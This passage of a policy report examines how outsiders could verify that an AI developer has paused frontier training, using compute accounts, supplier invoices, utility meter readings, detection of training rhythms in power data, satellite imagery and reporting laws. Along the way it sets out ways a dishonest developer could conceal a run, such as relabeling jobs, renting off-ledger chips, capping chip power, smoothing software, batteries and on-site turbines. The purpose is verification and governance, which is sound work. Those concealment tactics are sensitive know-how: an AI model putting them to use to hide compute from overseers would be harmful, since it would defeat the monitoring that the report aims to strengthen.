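The boundary between training and experiments is the hardest to draw, since many experiments consist of training a small model to test an idea. Experiments also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI examined spending on research and development compute at OpenAI ($5 billion in 2024), Z.ai ($216 million) and MiniMax ($141 million). At all three, most of the money went on something other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch warned that these shares of spending are not shares of FLOP, because chips running experiments spend more time waiting. This is a reason to publish chip-hours, which require only counting the chips and timing their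 use, and to convert them to FLOP afterwards.

A developer that stopped its large runs and gave the chips to its researchers could speed up its progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Moving all 80,000 training accelerators to experiments would triple the example developer's compute for experiments. If experiments count as the R&D compute in the formula, the same staff would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast. An account that listed only "training: 0%" would not show this, so it needs a separate line for experiments even if the pause allows them.

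The developer could count any job above 10^24 FLOP (about 700,000 chip-hours on the example developer's machines) as training. It would also have to treat jobs that pass a model from one to the next as a single job. Otherwise, it could split a large run into pieces and report each piece as an experiment.

The account needs at least two lines for inference, one for customers and one for the company's own use. Dean and Larsen count the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. If inference had only one line, a developer could continue much of its reinforcement learning and accurately report it under the same line as its chatbot. Dean and Larsen also separate out the customer traffic that the company later trains on, and give the classifiers that detect misuse their own line. In their example of a company that is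 not slowing down, 19% of the compute goes to customers, 4% to safeguard classifiers, and 64% to research that makes models more capable.

Idle time covers spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that nobody has switched on. A paused developer may have a lot of it. Reporting a training run as idle time would be a convenient way to hide it, but power use could reveal the run because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

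### How often to publish, and how exactly

Quarterly figures make a short pause hard to detect. A two-week stop to all training would lower the example developer's share for the quarter from 40% to 34%, a drop that a late delivery or a failed run could also cause. A six-week stop would lower it to 22%. Weekly figures would show when the share fell to zero, but they take more work to produce, and rivals could learn more from them about when runs begin and end. Dean and Larsen's two-week interval is a reasonable compromise for a six-week pause, though a two-week pause that straddled two reports would appear only as a reduced share in each.

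Exact figures have an advantage over ranges because they must add up to 100%. If the developer reported 10 to 30% for experiments, 40 to 60% for inference and 20 to 30% for idle time, it could spend up to 30% of its compute on training without contradicting any of the three. Ranges therefore work better for a single line of the account than for every line.

Dean and Larsen also propose that each report include an estimate of its own error rate, a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Random draws are effective at catching large lies. If the example developer filed a secret run of 10 million chip-hours among its experiments, the run would make up a fifth of that line, and the chance of 30 draws all missing it would be about 1 in 800. But someone other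 than the developer has to make the draw, and that person needs more than the developer's description to recognize the run.

### Reconciling the totals

So far the developer has only made its own figures agree with one another. In the last step, it compares them with records that it or others created for other purposes.

The number of chips in the ledger should be consistent with purchase records. If the example developer has bought 152,000 accelerators, sold or scrapped 9,000 and not yet installed 3,000, it should have 140,000 running, the number listed in the ledger.

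The rented chip-hours in the account should match the developer's invoices from cloud companies. If the account lists 60,000 accelerators rented for six weeks, that comes to 60.5 million chip-hours, or $121 million at $2 an hour. If the developer paid cloud companies $141 million for those six weeks, the account leaves out about 10 million chip-hours.

Customer usage should explain most of the inference. Companies bill customers by the token, a fragment of a word. For simplicity, all of the example developer's inference is for customers. Before the pause, it billed 120 trillion tokens and spent 66.5 million chip-hours serving them, or 1.8 million tokens per chip-hour. During the pause it billed 181 trillion, which at the same rate should have taken about 101 million chip-hours. The account lists 111 million chip-hours as inference, 10 million more than customer usage explains.

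There may be an innocent explanation, since longer conversations or a new model could have cut the number of tokens per chip-hour by 9%. A year of baseline figures would show whether swings of that size are normal.

### What a 5% gap could hide

Ten million chip-hours is 5% of what the example developer has. The fleet does 200,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and six weeks has about 3.6 million seconds, so the whole fleet does

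8 × 10^19 × 3.6 × 10^6 ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP,

and 5% of that is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25. An account that explained 95% of the compute, which would be a respectable result in most kinds of bookkeeping, would still leave room for a model above that line.

Recent models help show what 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the 5% gap, could train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) gives a figure of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, so the gap would cover that model more than three times over. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released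 that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this figure includes the later training stages and that many of the models used "considerably less". A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. The gap is about a seventh of 10^26 FLOP, which is probably too little for a leading Claude model but possibly enough for a smaller one, or for a good part of a larger model's RL.

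The amount of computing left unexplained grows with the size of the developer's fleet. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If each did as much useful work as one of the example developer's accelerators, 5% of the fleet's work over six weeks would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than was used to train most of the year's Claude models. Dean and Larsen thought that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% against a company trying hard to cheat. If they are right, an account of this kind can show that a large developer has stopped most of its training, but it can't rule out one substantial run.

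The EU's threshold has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when officials drafted the AI Act, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff. Developers have since come to rely heavily on other methods, such as reasoning training after pretraining and data generated by other models. A few percent of a developer's computing capacity may therefore matter more when used for reinforcement learning on an existing model than when used to pretrain a small new one.

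### Why outsiders need somebody else's records

A developer that is still training can fill in the table above with false figures. If the training runs on its own chips, it has to change some job labels and keep a few engineers quiet. If it rents 10,000 accelerators and leaves them off the ledger, it pays about $20 million for six weeks, well below the $100 million that the example developer gains from being believed. An account that no outsider has checked is therefore close to cheap talk, though slightly better, because a leaker or journalist can contradict more in a detailed table than in a one-line announcement.

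Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of developers that had paused could publish an account showing no training, and 80% of those still training could too. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an outsider who was 50% confident in the pause should become 53% confident after seeing such an account. If chip sellers and cloud companies send their own figures directly to whoever is checking, perhaps only 20% of those still training could still produce one. The ratio rises to 4.5 and the outsider's confidence to 82%. Most of the improvement in this example comes from records that the developer doesn't control.

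Suppliers hold many records that could be used to check a developer's account of its computing use. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing detailed about $800 billion in contracts for chips. Each seller or landlord in those contracts keeps its own books. A dishonest developer would need a supplier to falsify an invoice, or it would have to rent through a company that outsiders do not connect with it.

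Spending totals are too coarse for this purpose. At the example developer's prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, or about 0.14% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. A checker needs itemized invoices showing the number of accelerators and the dates.

Outside estimates of chip stocks help reveal larger omissions. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these estimates cover what a developer uses, which can differ a lot from what it owns because some developers rent most of their capacity. If a developer declared 200,000 accelerators, an outside estimate of 300,000 would call for an explanation, but with an estimate of 210,000 nobody could tell a hidden cluster from an ordinary error.

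Some of these estimates also depend on information from the developers. Epoch calculated OpenAI's 1.7 million from the total power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed, so the number isn't an independent check on OpenAI's honesty. Epoch was less certain about Anthropic. An estimate based on chip sales would be more useful as a check because its data would come from the sellers.

Even good records of a developer's own fleet don't cover training done elsewhere. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors effectively. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, and want companies to state explicitly that they are not using it. Scher and colleagues would have governments look for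 such compute by combining chip-sales tracking, compulsory reporting, power monitoring and inspections, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored building. No developer could impose a rule like that alone, so a voluntary account always depends partly on the developer's word that it includes all the compute the developer uses.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's list

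The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check a list of this kind in the early 1990s. South Africa had secretly built and then dismantled a small nuclear arsenal. In September 1991 it signed an agreement putting its nuclear material under IAEA inspection, and the next month it declared what it held. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the agency's member states knew of long-standing claims that the country might have had a weapons program and asked the IAEA to verify that the declaration was complete. South Africa's president did not announce the former program until March 1993, more than a year after inspectors began checking the declaration.

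IAEA inspectors could count and measure the highly enriched uranium that South Africa showed them. To find out whether there was more, they calculated how much the country could have made. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes the method. Uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, enters an enrichment plant in natural uranium and leaves in the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, so the amounts entering and leaving should match. In 1992, the amounts did not match at either of the country's two enrichment plants.

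The inspectors went back to the pilot plant, which had made the weapons material, and examined many thousands of records of its operation and shutdowns. They also studied technical reports on problems peculiar to the plant, such as chemical losses that had reduced its output. The apparent discrepancy shrank substantially. By September 1993 the agency considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared.

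This depended on luck. One inspector, in recollections published by the US laboratory PNNL, said that South Africa had kept 15 years of operating records against its own rules, and that nobody could have assessed the declaration without them. The inspectors also gave sheets from these records to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which all confirmed the dates.

South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons program, because it regarded the material as ordinary metal. It also had no records of how it had dismantled its first device, which it had built for a demonstration. The discrepancy at the second enrichment plant was still unresolved in September 1993. The IAEA reported that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities, which is weaker than finding that there were none.

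In a compute account, the sum of chip-hours corresponds to the uranium balance. The ledger shows how many hours the chips could have run, and the job records show how those hours were used. The records that engineers keep for their own purposes, such as repair tickets, scheduling records and cooling logs, correspond to the plant's old logs. A forger would have to make thousands of these records consistent with a false account and with each other. Many companies routinely delete such logs, so a developer can prepare by suspending automatic deletion well before it expects to pause.

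The comparison is less encouraging about speed and concealment. The IAEA took almost two years and more than 150 inspections, even with what it called extensive cooperation from the government. A rival deciding whether to match a six-week pause can't wait that long. Uranium also leaves physical evidence for decades, while a chip used to train a model looks the same a month later as one that wasn't.

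### What developers already disclose

Laws on training compute mostly concern single models. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26, but since June 2026 it has recommended lowering that to 10^25, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A developer whose model passes either threshold does not have to publish how much compute it has or how it divides that compute.

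Securities law has led to more disclosure. Anthropic had to file a prospectus before it sold shares to the public. Downing reported that the prospectus broke down a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that a later filing showed compute costs rising to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. Dean and Larsen want compute accounts to move into financial disclosures because a company that misleads investors in such documents risks penalties. But a six-month total that puts training and experiments in one category could not show a pause of a few weeks.

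In September, Anthropic also volunteered figures on how it allocates its compute, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute from 13 to 20 July, and research carried out by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic did not give the total, and the percentages cover a single week that it chose itself. They could still have formed a small part of a baseline for the RL pause that Anthropic disclosed in August, if the company had published a separate figure for RL that week and another during the pause.

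OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in November and December. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data and that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL). A flat loss curve would therefore be consistent with a pause in pretraining but would not be evidence of a pause in RL. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.

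### The objection that the figures help rivals

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". It proposed to let outside evaluators see such information and publish their conclusions. The concern about commercial sensitivity is reasonable, because a competitor could learn from a detailed weekly account how much a developer relies on reinforcement learning, which would be valuable if the developer's models were better. The competitor could also guess when the developer's next model was due.

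But Anthropic's own conduct suggests that a developer can bear the harm of publishing some figures. Within two months of that post, the company had revealed in its filing how it splits its compute spending, and had disclosed an upper limit on the training compute of most of its 2026 models. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this disclosure hurt the company competitively but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy.

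On the day of that disclosure, Anthropic refused to give a committee of the British Parliament the material it had removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in a document with the same title, argued that keeping the material from the public does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. The same argument applies to an account of computing use.

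A developer can make its public figures less useful to rivals by, among other things, delaying their release. Exact figures from six months ago reveal little about the next model, but they can still expose a lie, which gives the developer a reason not to tell one. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the figures during the pause would stop the developer from changing them unnoticed before release. The drawback of delay is that a rival deciding whether to pause needs current information.

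A developer can publish its computing use in bands, such as "training: under 5%". The width of the lowest band matters most. Five percent of the example developer's computing over six weeks is enough for a training run above 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to promise less than about 3.4% to rule one out. A developer with OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents would have to promise less than 0.4%. Higher bands can be wide, because whether inference took 50% or 60% of the fleet makes little difference to how credible a pause is.

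The developer can instead publish an index, with each line's baseline set at 100. The example developer would report that training fell from 100 to 0, experiments stayed at 100 and inference rose to 167. Rivals would not learn the actual amounts, which they would most like to know. The public, however, could not check the total against chip sales or work out how many FLOP a gap might hide, so someone trustworthy would need the real numbers. An index is probably the best choice for a complete stop, because the only sensitive part of reporting a fall from 40% to zero is the 40%, which the index omits.

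Any of these would lower the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model. If an index reduced the harm from 30 points to 10 in the earlier example with five developers, the one that had halved its training would net 40 points by disclosing. The one that had cut a quarter would net 15, more than the 12.5 it could expect if it stayed silent along with the developer that had cut nothing. Only that developer would have a reason to withhold its figures.

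## Releasing electricity records

Every accelerator in a building draws power, so a site's electricity record includes the power used by chips that a developer might leave out of its compute account. The company that sells the electricity also has its own reasons to get the total right.

### Who measures a data center's power

An electricity record is a series of meter readings, each giving the energy used over a short interval. The utility bills from a meter where its line enters the site. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, has figures for large electricity users. In a leased building, the landlord usually meters each tenant. The developer also has its own sensors, often on every server rack.

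These records differ in how finely they divide time. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that utilities compare a site's planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A site that strays too far from its plan may have to pay a penalty. The developer's own sensors take readings much more often. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the sensors at a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GPUs. The power supplies in each rack take a reading every tenth of a second, average the readings over a second and log the result every few seconds. But the readings are consistently too high, and Meta had to correct them against upstream sensors.

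Monthly bills are too coarse to show exactly when a pause began and ended. If OpenAI's stop from 25 September to 23 October had cut a site's power by 30%, the September bill would have fallen by 6% and the October bill by 21%. Fifteen-minute readings would show the hours when the load fell and came back.

A developer can have the utility send these readings directly to an outside recipient, such as an auditor, a university or a public website. Before the pause, the developer signs an authorization that names the meters, the period and the recipient. The period should begin at least a year before the pause, to provide a baseline, and end several weeks after it, so that outsiders can see the restart. The developer should also ask the utility to tell the recipient if the authorization is ever withdrawn. Otherwise, the recipient couldn't tell whether a gap in the data came from a withdrawal or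 a technical fault.

### Why a utility's readings are hard to fake

Suppose the example developer kept training and wanted its record to show 90 megawatts less than it used. Over six weeks, the utility would have to delete

90 MW × 1,008 hours ≈ 91,000 megawatt-hours.

At a hypothetical price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the utility would either give up $5.4 million or send a bill that contradicted the record. It would also have bought or generated the missing energy, so its supply would no longer match its sales, and the grid operator and the utility's regulator could both notice. Forging the record would require several utility employees to risk their jobs, and the utility to risk its license, to help a customer hide its power use.

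A developer could falsify electricity figures in its own spreadsheet without anyone's help. Even a genuine utility file loses much of its value as evidence if the developer is the one who passes it on, because the recipient can't tell whether someone has edited it.

A dishonest developer would therefore do better to change what the meter measures than to tamper with the meter. It could, for example, move the training to a site whose records it does not release.

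### From megawatts to accelerators

To keep the arithmetic simple, put the example developer's whole fleet behind one meter and assume that every chip is busy before the pause. The fleet draws 300 megawatts. If the developer stops training and leaves those 80,000 accelerators switched on but idle, each might draw a quarter of its full 1.5 kilowatts. The site then draws

120,000 × 1.5 kW + 80,000 × 0.375 kW = 180 MW + 30 MW = 210 MW.

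Anyone reading the meter would notice a fall of 90 megawatts. But if the developer switches the 80,000 chips to serving customers, the site will keep drawing close to 300 megawatts.

At this site, a meter accurate to 0.5% can detect differences of about 1.5 megawatts, the full draw of 1,000 accelerators. Running for six weeks, 1,000 accelerators could do about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. The meter is therefore very good for counting busy chips, but it can't be used to tell what they are computing.

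In practice, other changes at the site matter more than the meter's accuracy. Cooling, for example, takes more power in hot weather. When planning its site, Meta set aside about a tenth of the power at each main switchboard for cooling and other mechanical equipment, and on some summer days the equipment needed more. If cooling took a tenth of the example developer's power and that amount fell by a third in autumn, the site would draw 10 megawatts less, the same drop as from switching off 6,700 accelerators. An outsider should compare power use during the pause with the same weeks a year earlier, or correct for temperature.

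New chips, by contrast, raise the total. If the example developer added 35,000 accelerators over the six weeks, they would draw about 52 megawatts once busy. A 90-megawatt drop from stopping training would then appear in the records as a drop of only 38 megawatts, and someone who had not seen the chip inventory might think the developer had stopped less than half of its training.

A developer can also reduce its power use without reducing its training by the same proportion. Ardestani and colleagues estimated that limiting a GB200, one of Nvidia's accelerators, to 900 watts instead of 1,200 cuts its power use by 25% but its performance by only 12%. The GPUs took more than 70% of a rack's power at Meta's site. If the example developer's equipment behaved similarly, capping every chip would cut its power use by about 50 megawatts. The lost performance would be worth about 24 million chip-hours,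 or $48 million at $2 each. A dishonest developer could imitate a little over half the fall in power use at a cost of about half the $100 million it would gain from being believed. It could imitate less of the fall if it already capped its chips, as Meta does.

### Which pauses a meter can confirm

Electricity readings are strong evidence for a claim that a large block of accelerators at a particular site stopped computing on a particular day. They are also a good test of the idle time reported in a compute account. In the example account from the previous section, 7% of chip-hours were idle before the pause and 25% during it. With idle chips drawing a quarter of full power, the site should average 284 megawatts before the pause and 244 during it. If the developer had reported a training run as idle time, the average would have stayed near 284 megawatts.

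Most developers will not want to leave their chips idle. Idling 80,000 accelerators for six weeks saves the example developer about $5.4 million in electricity but costs it $160 million in lost sales. The absence of a fall in electricity use is therefore only weak evidence against a pause. Suppose 30% of developers that have paused show a fall this large, and 5% of those still training do, perhaps because they have moved the work elsewhere. Seeing the fall multiplies the odds of a real pause by 6, which raises an outsider's confidence from 50% to 86%. Seeing no fall multiplies the odds by about 0.74, which lowers that confidence from 50% to 42%.

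Of the pauses in 2026, OpenAI's stop after 20 September was the most likely to show up in electricity records, because it covered all training and evaluations. Even so, electricity use would have dipped only slightly if OpenAI had switched the chips to serving customers. Anthropic's pause in higher-risk RL environments covered an unknown share of its RL and might not have shown up at all.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining is harder still to show, because a run that never began causes no drop in power use. The site's earlier forecasts might help. Utilities compare planned with actual use, so a data center may have told its utility to expect more load in November. If the rise never came, the forecast would be evidence of a postponed run, and Anthropic could not have written it after the fact. But this would work only if the run needed new capacity, since the forecast would have been flat if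 the chips were already busy with other work.

### The rhythm of a training run

More frequent power measurements can sometimes show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips process their shares of the data at the same time, then wait while they exchange results and update the model. Choukse and colleagues found that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while communicating. Each cycle lasts from less than a second to tens of seconds.

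The whole site's load swings because the chips speed up and slow down together. In the paper's readings from a large job on racks of Nvidia H100s, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. They can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs. These swings worry grid engineers because generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies in the same frequency range. In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 megawatts from a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the grid, which stopped only when operators took the unit out of service.

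The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that inference produces no such rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times. A utility's billing records can't show whether the rhythm is present, because at one cycle a second, a 15-minute reading averages 900 cycles into a single number.

Seeing the cycle requires installing a faster meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out how fast it must be. They simulated a data center's power use with and without a dominant training run, and wrote a program to tell the two apart. The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. Then it looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame. It allows the frequency to drift slowly, because real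 runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested. Finally, it compares the strength of the strongest such frequency, measured across the frames, with a threshold that inference would exceed only 1% of the time.

The program detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected only a third of them. Simpler tests that looked for a fixed frequency failed once the rhythm began to drift.

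At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Of the eight ways they tried to disguise the training, only one, which made the steps highly irregular, hid much from the program. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but the program still caught 87% of such runs within a day. Watching for longer would have caught hardly any of the rest.

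If those figures held at a real site, a clean day would be about 7.7 times as probable after a real pause as during a disguised run, so seeing one would raise an outsider's confidence in the pause from 50% to 88%. The researchers also found that a small language model trained with the disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, the example developer would need another 75 million chip-hours, costing $150 million, which is more than it would gain from being believed.

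These numbers warrant caution. The power traces came from a simulation, because companies do not publish measurements of whole facilities, and the language model had only 30 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. The program also detects a regular cycle in power use rather than training itself. Running a model over a large batch of documents or the chips' own power controls can produce a similar cycle.

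The method could support a claim to have stopped all large training. It would have been much less useful in August, when OpenAI continued smaller runs, because a detected rhythm might have come from one of those. It may also miss RL, which looks much like inference from outside. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training, fine-tuning and inference but did not model RL separately.

A developer that wants to offer this evidence should let an outsider install and seal the fast meter well before the pause, to establish a baseline. It probably shouldn't publish the readings. The length of a cycle depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and how the developer spreads the work across its chips, all of which would interest a rival. An auditor could keep the raw data and publish only whether the cycles stopped.

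### Smoothing equipment

Developers have an innocent reason to remove this rhythm, which is to protect the grid. Utilities may limit how quickly a site's load can change and how far it can swing. Choukse and colleagues compared three ways to comply:

- Software can give the chips pointless calculations during the quiet part of each cycle. The version they built slowed training by less than 5%.
- The chip can refuse to let its power fall below a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, this used 10.5% more energy.
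- Batteries or other storage in the racks can charge during the quiet part and discharge during the busy part. This wastes little energy but costs more to install.

Companies already use methods that smooth the power swings of AI training. Meta's software removed the visible training pulses from the power use of a region-wide cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. An engineer can turn it on with a single setting. Oracle described a similar program in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* and said it had tested the program on real training jobs. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes putting energy storage in the racks to keep the swings within grid limits without changing the training software.

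Smoothing could make it much cheaper to hide a run. A 3% slowdown on 81 million chip-hours costs the example developer about $5 million, compared with $150 million for the irregular steps. But a load smooth enough for the grid may still have a detectable rhythm. Nvidia's power floor still lets each GPU's draw vary by at least 20% of its rated power. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated filling in the low-power part of the cycle, and their program still detected every run. Nobody has tried the program on a site that uses Meta's software, so it is unclear whether it would detect a run there.

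Large batteries are a more serious problem, because they could flatten the load completely. An outsider could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips. The meter could also go on the batteries themselves, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meter has to go there too.

Smoothing cannot make busy chips look idle. Filler calculations and power floors raise a site's average draw, and a battery can only shift energy by a few minutes or hours. To hide the example developer's 90 megawatts for six weeks, a battery would have to supply 91,000 megawatt-hours without recharging. Smoothing therefore weakens the evidence mainly when a developer says that its chips have moved to inference. That developer should disclose what smoothing it uses and keep the settings unchanged from the start of the baseline to the end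 of the pause, because the rhythm's disappearance would prove very little if the smoothing software was turned on the same day.

Mixing different jobs has a similar but milder effect. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modeled training and inference on a shared pool of GPUs, using records from an MIT computing cluster and Microsoft's language-model services. Combining them made total power demand smoother, but sudden rises and falls remained.

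### Power from elsewhere and shared meters

The utility's meter measures only the electricity that the utility delivers. Many new data centers also have gas turbines on site. If the example developer had enough turbines, it could keep training and generate 90 megawatts itself, and the utility's meter would still show the expected fall from 300 megawatts to 210.

A data center powered by its own gas turbines would still need fuel. At 40% efficiency, the turbines would burn gas containing about 227,000 megawatt-hours of energy in six weeks, and the gas company would meter and bill it. A developer with its own generators should therefore list every generator and release its gas records along with its electricity records. Outsiders can check part of the list. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, found that air-quality permits often name the turbine models and their capacities, and it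 used satellite images to see whether construction had begun.

In a shared building, one utility meter may cover many tenants. Suppose the example developer's 60,000 rented accelerators sit on a cloud company's 500-megawatt campus, and 40% of them had been training. Leaving those 24,000 idle would cut the campus's power by 27 megawatts, or about 5%. Another customer's new project could easily offset that drop. The cloud company would have to release readings for the rooms the developer rents, and even those would help only if no other customer's jobs ran on the same machines.

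A landlord or cloud company is also less independent than a utility, because the developer may be one of its largest customers. It would still have to falsify its accounts to help the developer cheat, since it bills by the meter or by the chip-hour. An outsider should ask for the utility's total for the campus as well, and check that the tenants' readings and the cooling load add up to it.

None of these records reveals a site that the developer has left off its list, so somebody still has to check the list.

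### What outsiders can check without permission

Satellite images are most useful for finding sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its database of AI data centers, three features together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: large cooling units outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Researchers identify the type of cooling, then count and measure the units and fans to estimate cooling capacity. They use that capacity to estimate how much power the computing equipment could use.

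At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed almost the same figure. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They corrected the model when they learned what the equipment was.

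Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With the same margin, an estimate for a 300-megawatt site would usually fall between 214 and 420 megawatts. That is accurate enough to find a large building missing from a developer's list, but not to detect a fall of 90 megawatts. The estimates are also of how much power a site could use, which a pause doesn't change, since the cooling units stay on the roof when the chips go idle.

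Thermal images come closer to showing activity. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to find out when a site has started operating and what equipment it has, but not to estimate how hard the chips are working. Repeated images might show that a whole building had gone cold, but chips switched from training to inference would produce about as much heat as before.

Views from above leave large gaps. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and often nobody outside the deal knows which customer uses a building or how much of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale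 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain the image analysis in detail, so other researchers would find it hard to repeat the work exactly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a similar model but sells access to it.

Permits and grid filings can supply some of the missing information. Data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the address, the owner and the building plans. Epoch AI had six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

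American grid authorities are also collecting more information about large users. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a requirement that utilities report loads of 50 megawatts or more to a registry, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. In November, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and PJM, a large regional grid operator, each sent FERC further proposals on computing loads, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. A government could use such a registry to find a 50-megawatt site missing from a developer's list. To check a pause, it would also need readings of electricity use over time.

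### What the law requires

The European Union already makes data centers report their energy use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires any site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. The report includes the site's total energy use, how much its computing equipment used and how much came from backup generators. Operators measure the total across every supply, so it includes on-site generation, which a utility's figures can miss. They must also keep a record of their meters and measuring points for at least ten years.

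These reports are too infrequent to show a pause. If the example developer left its training chips idle for six weeks, its energy use for the year would fall by about 3.5%, which a cool summer or a few late chip deliveries could also explain. The public also can't see the figures for individual sites. The Commission and national governments can, but must keep them confidential and publish only totals for each country and the EU. In July 2026 the Commission published a revised draft of rules for a compulsory rating and label, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, but the scheme concerns sustainability.

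The United States had no equivalent survey in force by early December 2026. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, had run voluntary pilots in three regions, for which it identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expected 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregate figures, but did not specify in the notice whether companies would have to answer. Comments were open until 26 January 2027. Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would also require the EIA to add computing loads to an existing form, according to 商傳媒.

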